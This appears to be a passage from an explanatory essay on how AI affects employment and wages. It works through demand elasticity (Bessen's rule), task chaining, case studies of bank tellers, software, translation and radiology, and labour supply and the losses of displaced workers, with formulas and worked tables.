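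It is also unclear which kind of task AI will remove. Earlier office software mostly took over the easier parts of professional jobs, but language models can also do work that took years to learn. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) built a model in which AI can help with a task, take it over or simplify it so that less skilled people can do it. In their model, AI narrowed wage inequality and raised average wages whether progress was slow or rapid, and simplification was the main reason inequality narrowed. But when a job becomes easier, as it did for Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks, newcomers gain an opportunity and the people who had already learned the harder version lose pay.

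### Chains of tasks and redrawn jobs

A task that people do better than AI can still go to AI because of the tasks around it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person who uses AI for a single step has to instruct it and check the result, but if AI does several steps in a row, the person instructs it once and checks only the final output.

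Suppose a report has three steps: gathering data, choosing the method and writing up the results. By hand they take 30, 15 and 30 minutes. AI gets them right in 90, 60 and 90 percent of attempts. The person spends 12 minutes instructing and checking the AI on each attempt, and repeats this until the result is right. If the person decides on each step separately, AI does the first and third in about 13 minutes each on average. The middle step would take 20 minutes with AI, so the person does it by hand in 15, and the whole report takes about 42 minutes.

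If AI does all three steps before the person checks anything, it gets all three right in 49 percent of attempts, so the person needs 12 ÷ 0.49, or about 25 minutes, on average. The firm therefore gives AI the middle step too, although the person is faster at it. AI would have to succeed at least 80 percent of the time to be worth using for that step alone, but about 36 percent is enough when it also does the other two.

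The researchers' earlier draft, *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (2025), tests the idea with O\*NET tasks, exposure ratings and records of how people use Anthropic's AI. The tasks AI does tend to be adjacent in a job's workflow. AI does less of the work in occupations where the steps suited to it are scattered, and it is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. A GPT model guessed the order of steps in each occupation, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

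The example also assumes that the person can recognise a bad report from the final version, but an error in the choice of method may not be visible there. When Noy and Zhang gave professionals ChatGPT, many handed in its first draft unchanged. If the people checking a chain's output did the same, the chain would save time by leaving mistakes uncorrected.

Over a longer period, firms can also move tasks from one job to another. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, asks why firms group certain tasks into one job. A worker's wage reflects the most expert task in the job, so an employer wastes money when a lawyer does the filing. But if the employer splits the work, whoever receives it has to reconstruct what the previous person did. Gans argues that firms set the boundaries between jobs by balancing the wasted wages against this extra work. AI that makes a handover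 easier, perhaps by summarising a case file, can change those boundaries without automating any task.

Reorganising jobs can also protect one worker at another's expense. Suppose a paralegal prepares standard contracts and a lawyer reviews them. If AI learns to prepare the contracts but only the lawyer knows enough about the client to direct it, the lawyer takes over preparing them with AI and the paralegal's job disappears. Gans shows that rules that protect the set of tasks in a senior job can have the same result. The O-ring model does not capture this loss because it includes only one worker, who keeps every task the machine does not take.

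Data from firms fit the idea that reorganisation affects employment more than the use of AI for individual tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 percent of firms reported cutting employment because of AI. Employment was more likely to be falling at firms that had deployed AI across business functions or invested in their operations to support it. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not associated with falling employment once the researchers accounted for those two factors. Struggling firms may be quicker both to cut staff and to reorganise around AI, so the pattern doesn't prove that reorganisation reduced employment.

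### When the remaining tasks don't stay with people

In the O-ring model, a worker gains from automation by concentrating on the tasks the machine cannot yet do well. This helps only while the machine does them worse than the worker. In AI research, for example, AI that writes code should leave people more time to choose experiments, but Claude Opus 5.5 has already outperformed human experts at choosing experiments too.

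The list of human tasks can also grow. Autor and Thompson point out that US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers as an occupation before 1990, or data scientists before 2018. In a model with a fixed list of tasks, automation can only shrink the set of activities left to people. But Autor and Thompson also warn that new expertise usually benefits people other than those whose skills lost value, and that it may not appear fast enough to make up for the losses.

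People also take time to move between tasks, whereas the worker in the four-task example switches instantly and at no cost. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI automation across the whole economy, makes the same assumption by default. When people move slowly, the tasks that remain for people hold back output for longer. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise the theory more broadly because most models compare the economy before and after a change in technology, and leave out the months of unemployment, the retraining and the pay cuts in between.

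The O-ring example also leaves out customer demand. When a machine matches the worker on two of the four tasks, output rises from 16 to 64, but the firm can pay the worker more only if customers will pay for the improvement.

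## Product demand: when cheaper output means more workers

If a firm's workers can produce four times as much, the firm must either sell a great deal more or employ fewer people. The outcome depends largely on how strongly customers respond to a lower price, which is measured by the price elasticity of demand (ε).

### Bessen's rule

The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives a simple rule for when higher productivity adds jobs in the industry that achieves it. Let the industry's output be

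q = A × L

where L is the number of workers and A is how much each one produces. If firms compete and labour is their only cost, the price equals the labour cost of one unit:

p = w / A

where w is the wage. Customers buy a quantity D(p) at that price, and the industry needs enough workers to produce it:

L = D(p) / A

If A rises by 1 percent, each unit takes 1 percent less labour, which on its own would cut employment by 1 percent. But the price also falls by 1 percent, so customers buy ε percent more. Employment therefore changes by (ε − 1) percent, growing if ε is above 1 and shrinking if it is below 1.

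In the example of the ten bookkeepers, software does the data entry that used to fill half their week. Each can now handle twice as many clients, and competition halves the fee. If ε stays the same as the fee falls, the firm's future depends on ε as follows.

| ε | Bookkeeping sold | Bookkeepers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 7 |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as much | 14 |
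| 2 | 4 times as much | 20 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which most experiments in real workplaces found that AI raised productivity by 15 to 30 percent. With a gain of 30 percent, employment would rise by 14 percent if the elasticity of product demand (ε) were 1.5 and fall by 12 percent if it were 0.5.

The rule holds only if firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If they keep half as profit, the price falls by half as much, and ε must exceed 2 before employment grows. Bessen also holds wages and customers' incomes constant and assumes that the industry is a small part of the economy. Most importantly, he assumes that AI makes workers more productive without replacing them completely. If a machine does the whole job, extra demand creates no work in that occupation.

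### Adding machines to the formula

Bessen's rule covers workers becoming more productive but does not include machines. A second formula, standard in labour economics, adds them. Suppose machines account for a share s of an industry's costs, wages account for the rest, and the price of machines falls by 1 percent.

Firms respond by using more machines per worker. The ratio rises by σ percent, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. To keep output the same, they then need sσ percent less labour. Meanwhile the cost of a unit of output falls by s percent, because machines make up only that share of it. Competition passes the saving on, and customers buy sε percent more, which takes sε percent more labour. Adding the two effects gives

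change in employment = s × (ε − σ) percent

The table applies this to a 10 percent fall in the price of machines when they account for 30 percent of costs.

| ε | σ | From extra sales | From substitution | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | +4.5% | −1.5% | +3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.5% | −1.5% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | +4.5% | −6% | −1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | +1.5% | −6% | −4.5% |

In the third row, demand is elastic but workers still lose jobs, because firms replace them faster than sales grow. When firms can swap workers for machines, elastic demand protects workers only if ε exceeds σ. People who say that elastic demand will protect workers usually have in mind Bessen's rule, which requires only that ε exceed 1.

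The formula assumes constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), competition among firms, and a fixed wage. In practice, a growing industry may have to raise pay to attract workers, and a shrinking one may cut it.

The formula is also accurate only for small price changes, and AI prices have fallen steeply. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months (quoted in Narayanan and Pace, 2025, *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*). If both elasticities stayed constant through a tenfold fall, employment would rise by 58 percent in the first row and fall by 86 percent in the last. When σ is 2, machines take a growing share of costs as they get cheaper, so each further price cut of the same percentage removes a larger share of the remaining jobs.

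### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen tested his rule on three American industries in which machines greatly reduced the labour needed per unit. He estimated ε near the start and end of each industry's records.

| Industry | Early estimate of ε | Late estimate of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

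During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. In the second half of the twentieth century, productivity kept rising but demand no longer rose in response. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Over the same years, the number in the steel industry fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports account for part of the decline, particularly in steel after 1982 and textiles after 1995.

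Bessen explains the reversal with an idea from Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1844 that people put a good to many uses and value each one differently. A family will pay a lot for its first set of clothes, less for a second set and less again for curtains. Suppose a customer has 100 possible uses for a yard of cloth, with values spread evenly from $0 to $10. A weaver earns $10 an hour, and the price of cloth covers only the weaver's time.

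| Price per yard | Yards bought | ε at that price | Hours of weaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| $8 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| $5 | 50 | 1 | 25 |
| $2 | 80 | 0.25 | 16 |
| $1 | 90 | 0.11 | 9 |

At $9, cloth is too expensive for most uses, so a price cut brings in many new purchases. At $2, the customer already has cloth for nearly everything, so a further cut adds few sales. Employment rises until the price falls to $5 and then declines, even though the technology improves steadily and the customer's tastes never change.

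Bessen calls his estimates "very rough", and his method partly determines the pattern. He assumed that the values people place on different uses follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and he proves that ε is then always high at high prices and low at low ones. The data could only show when each industry crossed from high to low ε. He also leaves out close substitutes, so competition from other materials could explain some of the late decline. Still, the model tracks the rise and fall of employment in three industries that peaked many decades apart, which a theory that automation always destroys jobs, or never does, cannot do.

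The same improvement in AI could therefore add jobs in one occupation and remove them in another. Many small businesses cannot afford a lawyer or a custom-built program, so demand for those services may respond to lower prices as demand for cloth did in 1810. But few firms will run payroll more often if it gets cheaper.

Cotton took more than a century to go from one stage to the other. If AI cuts prices much faster than the power loom did, demand for a service could saturate within a working life or even a few years. Bessen limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years for that reason, and because AI might eventually replace many occupations completely. He found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

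### Bank tellers

People who doubt that AI will destroy jobs often mention bank tellers. Cash machines arrived in the United States in the 1970s, and their number grew from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. Autor, drawing on Bessen's research, reports that the number of tellers nevertheless rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, but a branch with fewer staff cost less to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by more than 40 percent. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

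The case is weaker evidence for elastic demand than it looks. Bank deregulation also allowed more branches in these years, so some would have opened even if cash machines had never been introduced. If staffing per branch fell by exactly a third and branches grew by exactly 40 percent, the number of tellers would have fallen by about 7 percent, so even with deregulation, the growth in branches only roughly offset the fall in staffing per branch. Tellers also became a smaller share of all American workers. Some accounts overstate the figures. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, for example, puts the number of tellers in 2010 at nearly 600,000.

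The number of US bank branches began to fall after 2010. According to the Richmond Fed, another of the US central bank's regional banks, the country had more than 90,000 branches at the peak and had lost roughly 20,000 by 2023. With the same number of tellers per branch, the closures alone would have removed about 120,000 teller jobs. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the decline to the smartphone. Cash machines took over one of the teller's tasks and made branches cheaper to run, but banking apps gave customers a reason not to visit, so cheaper branches no longer attracted them.

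Neither formula would have predicted this in 2005, because both describe how customers respond when the price of a product falls, and the app was a different product.

Vanguard's chief economist argues in Fortune (2026) that a teller in mid-career in the 1980s had much less to fear than forecasters suggested. That is fair, since teller employment stayed stable for thirty years, which is most of a career. That stability would have been much less comfort to someone who became a teller in 2008.

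### Software

AI has changed software development as much as any occupation, and demand for software has so far been strong. In *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) estimates that inflation-adjusted output per American developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output has grown faster, by about 9.3 percent a year, so firms have needed more developers. The United States had 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared.

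These figures show that demand grew faster than productivity, but not that ε is above 1. Customers may have bought more software because it got cheaper, because they had more money, or because companies were rushing to build AI products. Bessen reasonably counts better quality and entirely new products as part of the response to technology, but demand from the rush to build AI products could fade quickly if enthusiasm for AI does.

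The Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, found that American job postings for software developers rose almost 15 percent between February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, and mid-2026. Postings for all jobs fell 7 percent. But software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, and senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase over the year to May 2026. Firms seem to want more people who can direct AI and check its work, while beginners gain much less.

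Evidence from individual firms is less encouraging. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the share prices of American companies in all industries moved with growth in the use of AI agents, which carry out multistep work by calling on other software. They took this as a sign of how much investors expected agents to affect each firm. Before Anthropic released a much more capable version of Claude Code in September 2025, this exposure had no detectable relation to firms' hiring plans. In the six months afterwards, a firm one standard deviation more exposed than average had 4.7 percent lower growth in job postings. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no significant change in senior ones. Advertised pay did not fall.

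This is consistent with Bessen's rule, which concerns a whole industry. Exposed firms can post fewer jobs while others expand, and most of the firms in the study do not sell software. A share price also reflects much besides AI. But if customers were responding strongly to cheaper products at these firms, they would probably hire more, at least eventually, and the researchers still found slower growth after nine months.

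Customers may also start to write their own software. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, argue that a company will do this when building, checking and maintaining a tool costs less than buying one. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 that they cite, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey does not show how much those purchases would have cost. Installations of commercial software and purchased software's share of US investment both kept growing.

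If customers build more of their own tools, software companies would be in the same position as the bank branches, and cutting prices would help them less because the alternative has improved too. Developers might still find work at the companies that build their own tools, although in many cases an accountant or engineer would build them with an AI agent.

More software also doesn't guarantee more use of it. Malo and colleagues describe research by Demirer and colleagues, who found many more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. People have limited time to spend on apps, so demand can saturate even when prices are low.

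### Translation, customer service and radiology

In translation, a large rise in volume may not help the people who used to do the work. Machine translation costs so little that people now use it for restaurant menus, product reviews and private messages that they would never have paid a translator to handle. Demand for translated text may therefore be very elastic. Suppose ε is 3 but σ is 5, because software can do most of the work as well as a freelancer. If machines account for 30 percent of costs, a further 10 percent fall in their price would increase the amount of translation by 9 percent and cut the work for translators by 6 percent.

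Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report a fall in online demand for freelance translation, which fits that pattern. Malo and colleagues cite another study in which demand for easily automated freelance work weakened relative to demand for work that needs manual skills. Neither finding measures ε, because records of freelance jobs leave out text that customers translate with free software. Translators of contracts and court documents are probably better protected, since mistakes are expensive and clients will pay for someone to check.

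Customers usually pay nothing to call customer service, so the price that matters is what each conversation costs the company. A company that pays for every minute of an agent's time has a reason to hide its telephone number and close the lines at night. If AI makes conversations cheap, the company may offer help at all hours and in more languages, and customers may ask questions they used to give up on. But the AI would handle much of this extra volume, and human agents would gain only from the cases it passes on.

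The evidence on hiring is mixed. Vivek Haldar discusses an argument that AI is creating jobs, based partly on rising job postings in customer service, and contrasts it with falling employment among young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, and they name customer service and software engineering as highly exposed. Postings can rise while young people's employment falls, because postings count advertised vacancies, including replacements for people who leave, while payrolls count people with jobs. An employer may advertise more posts for experienced agents while recruiting fewer beginners.

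Cheaper output is also less likely to preserve jobs when labour is a small part of the price, as in radiology. Suppose a scan costs $500, of which $100 pays for the radiologist's reading and the rest for the scanner, the building and other staff. If AI halves the reading time and the hospital passes on the whole saving, the price falls by only $50, or 10 percent. The number of scans would then have to double to keep the same radiologists busy. Very few products have demand that responsive, and an insured patient may not notice the price change at all. Bessen's rule gives a more optimistic result because it treats labour as the only cost.

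Radiologists can still do well for other reasons. Doctors may order more scans if results come back in an hour instead of a week, and an ageing population needs more scans whatever they cost. AI may also save much less than half the reading time, because the radiologist still has to look at the image and sign the report. Imas and his co-author note that 66 percent of doctors use at least one AI tool, mainly to dictate notes and support diagnosis, but that figure does not measure how many hours the tools save or how many more scans hospitals sell. The calculation suggests that if AI did halve the time per scan, lower prices would do little to protect radiologists' jobs.

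### Jevons's paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it. Better steam engines made coal-powered work cheaper, so factory owners found many more uses for it. Economists now call this Jevons's paradox, and it has become a popular answer to fears about AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" in 2025 as AI became cheaper, and the economist Torsten Slok has used the idea to argue that AI will not destroy jobs.

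Nadella was writing about the use of AI, which will very probably rise as it gets cheaper. Slok applies the coal argument to human work. He argues that AI makes an hour of a lawyer's time go further, as a better engine did with a ton of coal, so clients will buy more hours. This is Bessen's rule again, and clients will buy more hours only when ε is above 1.

The comparison also fails where AI can do the work alone. Steam engines always needed coal, however efficient they became, but some AI systems can draft a contract without a lawyer. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore adds a second condition, that firms cannot easily substitute technology for labour. Together, the two conditions require ε to exceed σ.

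Narayanan and Pace suspect that some technology executives find the paradox convenient. They describe the appeal to it as a possible "sleight-of-hand", because the enormous investments in AI seem to depend on AI products capturing most of the spending in a market, not just on people using AI more. In their model, buyers choose between human-made and AI-made goods. Suppose the two sell equally well at the same price, and the AI version's price then falls to a tenth. AI's share of spending drops from half to 24 percent if σ between them is 0.5, but rises to 91 percent if σ is 2. A company that expects the second outcome expects customers to move most of their spending on human-made goods to AI, although it can truthfully say that cheaper AI leads to more use of AI.

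Even where the paradox holds for an industry, it may not hold for the workers in it. Fortune (2026), in an article about Slok's argument, points out that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew. The extra demand was for work that most bookkeepers were not qualified to do, and it went to a smaller number of highly qualified accountants.

### A simulated labour market

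Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, used a computer simulation to show how much depends on ε. The simulation has 300 job seekers and 25 firms, each starting with eight positions. AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. They cost 70 percent of a human wage, apply to five firms every period and never tire, while people need time to find openings. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and they dismiss a person when an AI would save enough to cover the cost of dismissal. They add positions when they expect to sell the extra output profitably.

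Fofanah ran each version 30 times with the AI applicants and 30 times without them. The table gives the average difference.

| ε | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | Fewer people employed | People dismissed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 22 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 9 |

At an ε of 8, the effect on unemployment is too small to distinguish from zero. AI still ends up with about a third of the jobs in every row. Firms create new positions for AI when demand is elastic, but when it is less elastic, AI takes positions that people would have held. If Fofanah prevents firms from changing their number of positions, unemployment rises by 23.7 points.

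In this simulated economy, unemployment rises by 4.1 points when AI costs 70 percent as much as a person and by 9.2 points when it costs the same, even though firms dismiss nobody at the higher price. Expensive AI gives firms little reason to expand, and AI applicants still win many of the openings because they keep applying. A tax that made AI more expensive would therefore hurt workers in the simulation.

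These results are not evidence about real unemployment, because Fofanah chose the parameters for illustration, wages cannot fall, and every AI worker does a whole job. The simulation also covers only values of ε above 1, which excludes the inelastic demand that Bessen estimated for cotton, steel and cars in their later years. The values of 4 and 8 look high for a whole industry. A single firm can face demand that elastic because a price cut attracts its rivals' customers, but the rivals and their workers then lose those sales.

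### The missing data

Economists know surprisingly little about ε for the services that AI affects most. According to The Argument, Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data. In their essay, Imas and his co-author say that the elasticity of consumer demand and the number of tasks in a job decide how exposure to AI affects it. Without better data, Richmond's study of 921 occupations had to use an AI model's guesses of ε.

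Prices and sales alone are not enough to measure ε, because software got better as well as cheaper after 2022, and customers had other reasons to buy it. Researchers would need cases where prices changed for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a law firm cutting its fees in some cities before others. They would also need to update their estimates regularly, because an estimate made while most customers cannot afford a service will be too high once they can.

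## Labour supply: whether displacement appears as lost jobs or lower pay

The formulas for product demand hold the wage fixed, but pay also changes when firms need fewer people. Some workers accept lower pay to stay, and an employer may keep a cheaper worker on tasks it would otherwise give to a machine. The same advance in AI can therefore lead mainly to job losses in one occupation and mainly to lower pay in another.

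### How the loss divides

Let S be the elasticity of labour supply to an occupation. Let D be the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employers cut their workforce when pay rises by 1 percent. D follows from the elasticities of substitution (σ) and product demand (ε). If machines account for a share s of costs,

D = s × σ + (1 − s) × ε

because higher pay leads firms to use more machines and also raises the price to customers. With s at 0.3 and both elasticities at 0.5, D is 0.5.

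Suppose AI reduces the demand for a kind of worker by x percent at the old wage. If the wage then falls by v percent, employers want x − D × v percent fewer workers than before, and S × v percent of the workers leave. The wage stops falling when these two numbers are equal, which gives

fall in wage = x / (S + D)

fall in employment = x × S / (S + D)

The table shows the result when x is 10 and D is 0.5.

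| S | Change in jobs | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.7% | −16.7% |
| 0.5 | −5% | −10% |
| 2 | −8% | −4% |
| 10 | −9.5% | −1% |

Suppose 10,000 translators earn $60,000 each. If few of them can do anything else (S = 0.1), about 9,830 stay and their pay drops to $50,000. If many can move to comparable work (S = 2), 9,200 stay and earn $57,600. Counting only jobs would miss most of the harm in the first case, where pay falls by a sixth.

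These formulas are accurate for small changes and assume that pay can fall. If a minimum wage or union contract prevents that, the full 10 percent of workers lose their jobs. Many of them would have stayed for less money, unlike the translators who left because they had a good alternative.

American manufacturing reacted somewhat like this to Chinese imports. In *Interview with David Autor* (Clement, 2016), Autor says he was surprised by what happened in towns that competed with those imports. Wages fell modestly, many people became unemployed or stopped looking for work, and other local industries did not grow to make up for it. Standard trade models had assumed that displaced workers would quickly find other jobs.

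### When newcomers share the gain

The same formulas apply when AI raises demand for an occupation's workers. If demand rises by 10 percent and S is 0.1, pay rises by 16.7 percent and employment by 1.7 percent. If S is 2, pay rises by only 4 percent, because newcomers increase the workforce by 8 percent.

Autor used real-estate agents as an example of entry wiping out a gain completely. American agents typically charged 6 percent of the sale price, so a rise in house prices increased their income from each sale without making the work much harder. Hsieh's *The Tragedy of the Commission* compares Boston and Minneapolis. In Boston, the price of a house rose from $100,000 in 1980 to $200,000 in 1990, but the average agent's sales fell from 6 houses a year to 3.3. At 6 percent, commissions per agent rose only from $36,000 to $39,600. In Minneapolis, where the price stayed at $100,000, the average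 agent sold 6.6 houses in 1990, which also comes to $39,600.

Hsieh and Moretti (2002), in *Can Free Entry be Inefficient?*, found the same pattern across American cities. Where land became more expensive, a larger share of workers became real estate agents, each agent sold fewer houses per hour, and their real wage did not change. Autor, in *Applied Competitive Analysis*, explains this with a model in which agents divide a fixed total commission. Each new agent takes income from existing ones, and home sellers gain nothing because the commission rate doesn't fall.

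Later data suggest that entry removes most of the gain but not all of it. *Real Estate Agent Earnings and Local Housing Prices* (Hirsch, Macpherson and Qu, 2022) found that where homes cost 10 percent more, agents earned about 3 percent more and workers overall about 2 percent more. If the number of sales is the same, total commissions are 10 percent higher, so there must be about 7 percent more agents. A gain of 1 percent over other local workers would then have attracted 7 percent more agents, which implies an S of roughly 7. This calculation is rough, partly because about half of the agents in the survey did not report their earnings.

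In most markets newcomers can also cut prices, so customers get some of the benefit that home sellers missed because the commission was fixed. The effect on existing workers is similar, though. If AI let people prepare tax returns after a week's training, the number of preparers could grow quickly while their pay stayed close to what newcomers could earn elsewhere. When AI removes the expert part of a job, as scanners did for inventory clerks, it raises S as well as changing demand.

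### What makes it easy to enter or leave

Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025), in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks when Occupational Labour Supplies are Heterogeneous*, estimated supply elasticities from records of German workers moving between occupations. They checked the estimates against licensing rules and against how similar the tasks of different occupations are.

Long training makes supply inelastic in both directions. A hospital that needs more radiologists has to wait years for them to qualify, so a rise in demand mostly raises pay. Radiologists who left would lose the value of their training, and many would accept a pay cut instead. A licence also limits entry, but it does not stop anyone from leaving.

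Age matters because older people have less time to benefit from retraining and are less willing to move. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 73 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 who lost a long-held job between 2023 and 2025 were working again in January 2026, compared with 57 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, review research on how location and savings affect displaced workers. In Sweden, workers in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more earnings after displacement than similar workers in dense ones. Savings let people search for longer instead of taking the first offer, but may not lead to a better job. In one study, severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened the search but had no meaningful effect on the wage in the next job.

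S also grows with time, because few people retrain in the first year, but over ten years older workers retire and young people choose other careers. If pay can fall, a drop in demand may therefore reduce wages first and the number of workers later.

### What displaced workers lose

Most people who lose a job eventually find another, often at lower pay. Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses*, found that the earnings of Americans displaced during the Great Recession fell mainly because their hourly pay dropped when they lost their jobs and then recovered slowly, if at all.

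The latest federal survey found that 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025, 746,000 more than in the previous survey period. About two-thirds were working again by January 2026, much the same share as in the previous survey. But among those who had returned to full-time work, only 49 percent earned at least as much as in their old job, down from 62 percent. Unusually fast pay growth in 2021 and 2022 may have raised the earlier share. The survey covers every cause of displacement, so neither the rise in job losses nor the fall in the share matching their old pay can be attributed to AI.

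Earlier research found lasting earnings losses of 15 to 25 percent after displacement, according to a summary by Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025). Their study *Adjusters and Casualties* (2025) suggests that this average does not describe most workers. They followed people who lost jobs when West German plants closed between 2000 and 2005, and compared each with a weighted average of similar workers whose firms survived. The most common loss over five years was about three months' pay. Nearly a quarter of the displaced workers earned more than their comparison group, and a small number with catastrophic losses accounted for most of the average loss.

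Workers who recovered had usually changed firm, occupation or region straight away. Those who did badly moved later and kept changing jobs without regaining their old earnings. Age, education and the other recorded characteristics explained less than 20 percent of the variation, so it is hard to predict who will recover. The pattern doesn't prove that moving sooner would have helped the others, because some of the quick movers may have had better offers.

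A plant closure is also a milder shock than a technology that makes a skill obsolete, because a welder whose factory closes can still look for welding work elsewhere. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in the old occupation require skills that displaced workers lack, so they move to lower-paying occupations that still use the skills they have.

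*Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs study of more than 20,000 Americans. Over the ten years after losing a job to technology, workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others displaced by technology. Goldman concludes that worries about new graduates may be misplaced, but the study follows people who lost a job, so it doesn't cover graduates who never get a first one.

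Displaced workers lose more when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, cited in Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* (2021), found that men displaced when unemployment was above 8 percent lost twice as much as those displaced when it was below 6 percent. If AI reduced demand in many occupations at once, displaced workers would compete for the same remaining jobs, and S would be lower than single-occupation estimates suggest.

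### How well exposed workers could move

Manning and Aguirre tried to measure how well American workers could cope if AI displaced them. They scored 356 occupations, covering 96 percent of the workforce, on workers' easily spent savings, how closely their skills match those of other occupations, how dense their local labour markets are, and the share aged 55 or over. They weighted the four measures equally and compared the result with the 2023 exposure scores.

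Workers in the occupations most exposed to AI tended to be better placed to move. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million were in the bottom quarter for capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative work. Web designers and secretaries in general offices had fairly similar exposure scores (68 and 59 percent), but web designers scored 100 out of 100 for capacity to adapt and the secretaries scored 14.

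These 6.1 million people are spread fairly evenly across the country. In nine out of ten metropolitan areas and smaller towns, they make up between 3.1 and 5.2 percent of workers. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, which employ many administrators. AI is therefore less likely than Chinese imports were to concentrate job losses in a few towns, but a displaced secretary also has less to gain by moving to another city.

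The result for professionals is less reassuring than it looks, because their advantage comes partly from savings. Of the index's four components, savings had the strongest correlation with exposure (0.59), and transferable skills had a much weaker one (0.23). Savings let professionals stay out of work for longer and protect them from hardship, but may not restore their old pay. Manning and Aguirre also cite a study in which college graduates lost 20 percent of their wages after displacement and high-school dropouts lost 3 percent. A web designer's skills transfer best to other computer work, which AI may be taking over too. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that their index could mislead if AI made whole groups of skills redundant.

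Moving also requires an employer who is hiring. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, used US survey data to follow people into and out of work. Since language models came into use, the rates at which unemployed people find jobs and employed people change jobs have both fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others. These workers' risk of losing a job has not risen noticeably more. Ahn and Carollo see recent signs of recovery in both rates. While the slowdown lasts, exposed workers have a harder time using their savings and transferable skills to move.

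### Hours in the economy as a whole

For one occupation, S depends largely on what other jobs people could do. Across the whole economy, the alternative to paid work is unpaid time, including leisure, study, retirement and looking after children. Most people need a wage, so the supply of work responds much less to pay than it does in a single occupation. Hirsch and colleagues describe the elasticity of hours among people already in work as close to zero. If demand for human labour fell everywhere and nothing kept wages from falling, the formulas would predict a large fall in pay and a small fall in employment, as in the first row of the table.

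Higher pay has two opposite effects on how much people want to work. People give up more money for each hour they take off, which gives them a reason to work longer. Economists call this the substitution effect. But higher pay also makes people richer, so they can afford more time off. This is the income effect.

A textbook model shows how the two combine. Suppose a person has T hours a week to divide between work and leisure, earns a wage w, and also receives an income N without working. If b measures how much the person values leisure relative to consumption, and each further percentage increase in either is worth the same, the hours worked are

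h = (T − b × N/w) / (1 + b)

The table uses T = 100 and b = 1.5.

| Hourly wage | Weekly income without working | Hours worked per week |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | $0 | 40 |
| $25 | $0 | 40 |
| $50 | $0 | 40 |
| $25 | $500 | 28 |
| $50 | $500 | 34 |
| $25 | $1,000 | 16 |
| $25 | $1,667 | 0 |

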